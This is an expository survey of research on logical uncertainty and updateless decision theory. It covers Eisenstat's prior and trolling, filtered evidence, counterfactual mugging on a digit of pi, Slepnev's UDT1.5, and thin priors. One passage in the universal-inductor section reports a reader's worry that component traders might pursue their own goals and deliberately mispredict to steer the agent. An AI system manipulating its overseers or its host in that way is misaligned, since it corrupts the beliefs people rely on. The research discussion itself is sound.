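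The floor gives long sentences very little protection. One reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn presentation of the result, pointed out that the length weights must have a finite total, so only finitely many sentences have a floor above any given level. A first-order sentence about the last digit of the googolth prime has to describe how to count primes, which would probably take more than a thousand bits. Its floor would then be below 10⁻³⁰⁰, and the guarantee would allow a troll to move the sentence's probability almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The reader also found it unnatural to protect a few members of an infinite family of similar statements and leave the rest exposed.

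An agent using Eisenstat's prior also learns very little from patterns. It expects the next theorem to come from the same fixed distribution, however many theorems of one kind it has seen. Seeing proofs of φ(1) to φ(1,000,000) need not make it expect φ(1,000,001), unless it also sees a law connecting them. It also wouldn't learn that a troll is showing it only evidence against A. In a later post, Demski calls the prior "dumb" because it assumes that if a hidden law exists, the agent will eventually see the law itself.

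*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, from February 2018, describes an attempt to add learning. The process also draws programs that act as constraints. Each program reads the list of sentences so far and accepts or rejects a proposed addition within a time limit. If some programs accept S and others accept "not S", the process picks a side at random, with probability proportional to its total weight, and discards the programs on the other side. Programs that fit every theorem the agent sees remain, and those that conflict with them are gradually removed.

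The attempt has a gap, which its author noticed soon afterwards. A useful constraint might reject any list that contains a, b, φ and "a and b together imply not φ". For some lists, such a constraint must reject both φ and "not φ", and the process then discards the constraint. The agent therefore becomes nearly certain that a constraint which has held in every case so far will fail later.

### Learning from someone who chooses what to say

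Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) suggests that this difficulty is general. Filtered evidence is evidence that someone has selected. The textbook treatment is to condition on "the speaker told me X" instead of on X, as Eisenstat's prior does with proofs. Demski argues that a listener who does this can't have all four of the following:

- Rich hypotheses. For any list of statements that a program can produce, the listener gives some probability to the speaker producing that list.
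- Trust. The listener is certain of X if the speaker claims X.
- Minimal consistency. The probabilities of X and "not X" never add up to more than 1.
- Computable beliefs.

Suppose the speaker recites the theorems of Peano arithmetic in a fixed order. The listener initially gives this hypothesis a probability of 1/1,000, and the alternatives together give each successive claim a probability of 1/2. After ten claims, the odds are 1,024 to 999 in favor of the hypothesis, so its probability is just over 1/2. The listener must now give each theorem a probability above 1/2 of being claimed eventually. Because it trusts the speaker, it must also give each theorem a probability above 1/2 of being true, and every refutable statement a probability below 1/2. A program could again use these probabilities to sort provable statements from refutable ones, so the listener's beliefs can't be computable.

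The listener cannot work out now everything the speaker will ever claim, though each claim might be easy to predict just before it comes. Demski labels the result a theorem or conjecture because he wasn't sure his definition of rich hypotheses was exactly right. The result also doesn't prove that every prior capable of learning can be trolled.

Readers disagreed about the source of the trouble. One blamed the trust condition because it covers everything the speaker will ever say. Another thought honesty had little to do with it and blamed the requirement that the listener believe now all the consequences of a process that never ends. The first reader suggested that the listener use two partial hypotheses, one that the speaker's past answers are correct and another that predicts what the speaker will say next. An agent can use each of these without working out everything they imply together.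 Demski liked the suggestion but was uneasy about an agent that can't represent the idea of a perfectly honest speaker. He accepted that the argument is best understood as a limit on attempts to make Eisenstat's prior learn more.

Logical inductors, the markets of betting programs described earlier, work with partial hypotheses, since a trader can specialize in one kind of sentence. They accept theorems in any order without modeling who chose them, and their prices still converge. But they don't update by conditioning, so they avoid trolls by giving up the property that led Demski to use conditioning.

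### Paying because a digit is even

Wanting an earlier self's approval raises the harder question of whether an agent should abandon its logical prior once it knows the answer. The usual test case is counterfactual mugging. Omega, a hypothetical being that predicts choices without error, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for money. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent a much larger sum, but only if the agent would have paid on tails.

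In 2009 Vladimir Nesov replaced the coin with a digit of π in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. Suppose Omega uses the 10,000th decimal digit. If it is even, Omega asks for $1,000. If it is odd, Omega pays $1,000,000 to an agent that would have paid had the digit been even. (These sums come from a later discussion; Nesov used $100 and $10,000.)

An agent that hasn't computed the digit gives even and odd probability 1/2 each. A policy of paying is then worth 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000, or $499,500, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that has computed the digit knows that it is 8 and that the million dollars was never available, so paying looks like a loss of $1,000.

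*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (Slepnev, 2012) argues for paying anyway. Suppose an agent has to write a successor program that will face Omega, and the agent will receive the winnings. The agent can't compute the digit, but the successor will be able to. The agent only has to decide whether the successor pays when asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $1,000,000 if the digit is odd and loses $1,000 if it is even. If the agent considers odd and even equally likely, it should accept. So it writes a successor that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even.

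An agent that would refuse in that position has a reason to replace itself with one that pays. To avoid this, it would have to start with a logical prior and keep judging its policies by that prior, whatever it computes later. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless.

Slepnev found this conclusion startling. To a successor that can compute the digit easily, Omega's request is like a demand for money because 2 + 2 = 4. An updateless agent would keep giving weight to worlds where 2 + 2 = 5 and make sacrifices to benefit its copies there. With a coin, one can at least say it might have landed the other way. One reader called caring about such worlds a type error, because an agent can care about what mathematical statements describe, but hardly about the statements themselves.

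Another objection is that the problem may not be well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to determine what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, which a sound verification could never have shown. Nesov answers that Omega can find where the agent's code calls its routine for digits of π, replace the result with "even", and run the altered program to see whether it pays.

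A reader replied that this has no objective answer, because the result depends on how Omega's program carries out the surgery. The difficulty is clearer if one asks what the agent would do if 1 were even. Nesov thought this case differed in degree from that of a remote digit. Knowledge of a remote digit is stored in one place in the agent's program, while the fact that 1 is odd affects almost everything. Omega can avoid the issue by predicting what the agent would do if someone told it that the digit was even, which only requires running the agent's ordinary code on that message.

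The surgery also suggests a reason to pay that doesn't involve impossible worlds. An agent whose routine returns "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or the agent is itself the altered copy inside Omega's prediction. If the agent is the copy, paying earns the original a million dollars. This argument holds only if Omega runs such a copy, and Omega might predict the choice in some other way.

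The choice of prior matters more for an updateless agent than for one that updates. Paying on the digit of π is worthwhile if the prior probability of "odd" is above 1/1,001, so a moderate error in the prior does no harm. But suppose Omega pays $1,000,000 if the googolth prime ends in 9, and asks for $1,000 if it doesn't. If each possible last digit has probability 1/4, the policy of paying is worth $249,250. If sentences in Peano notation are weighted by length, 9 has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the policy is worth almost exactly −$1,000. An agent that updates could correct this bias by examining smaller primes. An updateless agent keeps using the distorted prior to judge its policies, and smaller primes help only if under that prior they are already evidence about the googolth.

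A version of the problem arises without Omega. In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), Wei Dai considers parties who are building an AI together and want different things. They could agree now on how much weight each party's goals will get, although those weights will probably look wrong once they know the relevant logical facts. Or they could let the AI set the weights later, when it knows more, but waiting may ruin a bargain that everyone would have accepted before learning those facts.

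### Weighting theories that may be inconsistent

An updateless agent still needs a way to compute things, because if it ignored every result, it would treat a simple bet on a digit of π as a gamble even when it could look up the digit. Slepnev wanted an agent that pays Omega but computes the digit before an ordinary bet. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes his solution, which he called UDT1.5.

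The agent starts with a weighted list of theories. For the mugging, the list might contain two theories, each with weight 1/2: Peano arithmetic plus "the digit is even" and Peano arithmetic plus "the digit is odd". One of them is inconsistent, but the agent's creators didn't know which. To find out what an option leads to, the agent draws a theory and then a random proof in it, and uses the method of weighted proofs from the workshop. An inconsistent theory also proves absurd results, but if the digit is hard to compute, those proofs are long and the agent rarely draws them.

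With only this much, the agent would still accept or refuse a straight bet at even odds. Slepnev therefore borrowed an idea from Wei Dai and had the agent choose a program to run instead of an answer to give. One available program computes the digit first. Suppose someone offers a ticket for 40 cents that pays a dollar if the digit is even. Ignoring the cost of computation, the programs compare as follows:

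| Program | Result in the "even" theory | Result in the "odd" theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket: buy without computing | +$0.60 | −$0.40 | +$0.10 |
| Ticket: compute, buy only if even | +$0.60 | $0 | +$0.30 |
| Omega: pay whenever asked | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$499,500 |
| Omega: compute, refuse if even | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the "odd" theory, a short proof shows that the second program doesn't buy the ticket. The proof takes "the digit is odd" as an axiom and never traces the actual computation. The agent therefore uses the same prior in both problems, and chooses to compute the digit before deciding on the ticket and to pay Omega. Knowing the digit helps in both theories in the ordinary bet, but in the mugging, an agent that would act on that knowledge loses the million dollars in the "odd" theory.

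Slepnev's formula pools the proofs from all the theories before it computes their shares, so it doesn't quite produce these averages. A theory counts for more if its relevant proof is shorter. If the proof that paying loses $1,000 is 12 bits shorter than the proof that it gains $1,000,000, the "even" theory gets 4,096 times the weight of the other. Paying is then worth about −$756, and the agent refuses. Computing the shares within each theory and then averaging would avoid this, but the method would still have the other problems of weighting proofs by length, including Eisenstat's counterexample.

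The method also stops giving clear answers for very easy facts. A theory that contains "1 is even" leads to a contradiction in a few lines, so absurd results have short proofs too. This may be acceptable. A participant in the discussion of Slepnev's 2012 post suggested that a mathematical fact can serve as a coin only if it is harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. No earlier version of the agent would have been unsure whether 1 = 1, so none would have wanted to bet on it.

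### Thin priors

UDT1.5 takes its list of theories from the agent's creators and leaves open where a general list would come from. Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, stated in 2017 what a suitable prior would have to do, and credits much of the idea to a colleague, Jessica. He asks for what he calls a thin prior, one that a program can compute but that doesn't absorb mathematical facts on its own. It has four requirements:

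- The agent can work out the prior's probabilities more precisely by thinking longer, but this must not build in new logical facts. A prior builds in a fact when it begins to penalize worlds in which the fact is false.
- The prior reflects the consequences of different policies well enough for the agent to choose between them.
- The agent can learn from the results of computations when it explicitly conditions on them.
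- The prior is thin and not merely small, a distinction explained below.

The prior may contain some facts from the beginning. The agent then won't make deals that depend on those facts being false, but this causes no conflict between its earlier and later selves, because both know the facts. Benson-Tilsen compares choosing the prior to choosing the distribution with the most entropy, which reflects the information one has and assumes nothing more. He also suspects that the consequences of policies may depend partly on human judgment, in which case mathematics alone couldn't identify a good thin prior.

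Logical inductors fail the first requirement. A universal inductor is a variant that is given no theorems and can be told facts only by conditioning on them. *Universal Inductors* expresses the hope that it would provide a better framework for updateless reasoning about logic, but its traders can compute facts for themselves. An early version gives a remote binary digit of π a probability of at best around 1/2 of being 1. Once a trader has had time to compute the digit, the probability is close to 0 or 1, even though no one has conditioned on the answer. One can't then recover what the inductor would have believed if the computation had come out the other way.

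*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* attributes the failure of one such design to confusing two kinds of ignorance. The agent stayed uncommitted about which logical theory it was in, but not about the results of computations. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's post thought the hidden learning was also a problem apart from decisions, because some traders might have goals of their own and deliberately make bad predictions to influence the agent.

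A small prior is easier to obtain. The agent computes one finite set of beliefs, stops, and uses those beliefs to decide which computations to run next and how to respond to the results. Benson-Tilsen attributes this idea to Christiano. The agent would be stable because it never changes the beliefs by which it judges its policies. But we can say only that it will later do whatever looked best at one early moment. Benson-Tilsen would accept a small prior if it had enough information to learn from later computations and if people understood it well.

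Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, from December 2017, comes close to this. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its early prices to choose a policy for all its later actions. Those prices don't yet settle the digit, so a policy of paying Omega can still look good. But a logical inductor's first prices are largely arbitrary, since only a few traders have joined, and later prices reflect facts that the agent should have treated as uncertain. Demski asks whether there is a principled way to choose a stopping time between these extremes. A single stopping time may not suit every problem, because a trader can compute the 10,000th digit of π long before the market's prices on harder questions become informative.

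His *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, from earlier that year, offers a substitute for updatelessness, but it requires a sound way to reason about what would follow if a logical fact were different. Nobody has found one, so the approach depends on solving another open problem.

Eisenstat's prior, published a year after Benson-Tilsen's list of four requirements, satisfies part of the list. More computation makes its probabilities more precise without incorporating any new theorem, and an agent using it can condition on results as they arrive. But the prior accounts only for what follows by truth tables, so the agent can't trace what a policy would lead to until someone gives it the relevant theorems. No published prior appears to meet all four requirements.

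Some researchers now doubt that agents should aim to be updateless. A participant in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* grants that an agent that only wants to do well by its prior should be updateless, but treats this as one consideration among several. Two agents with different fixed priors might each hold out for terms that look fair by their own prior, and so miss agreements that would benefit both.
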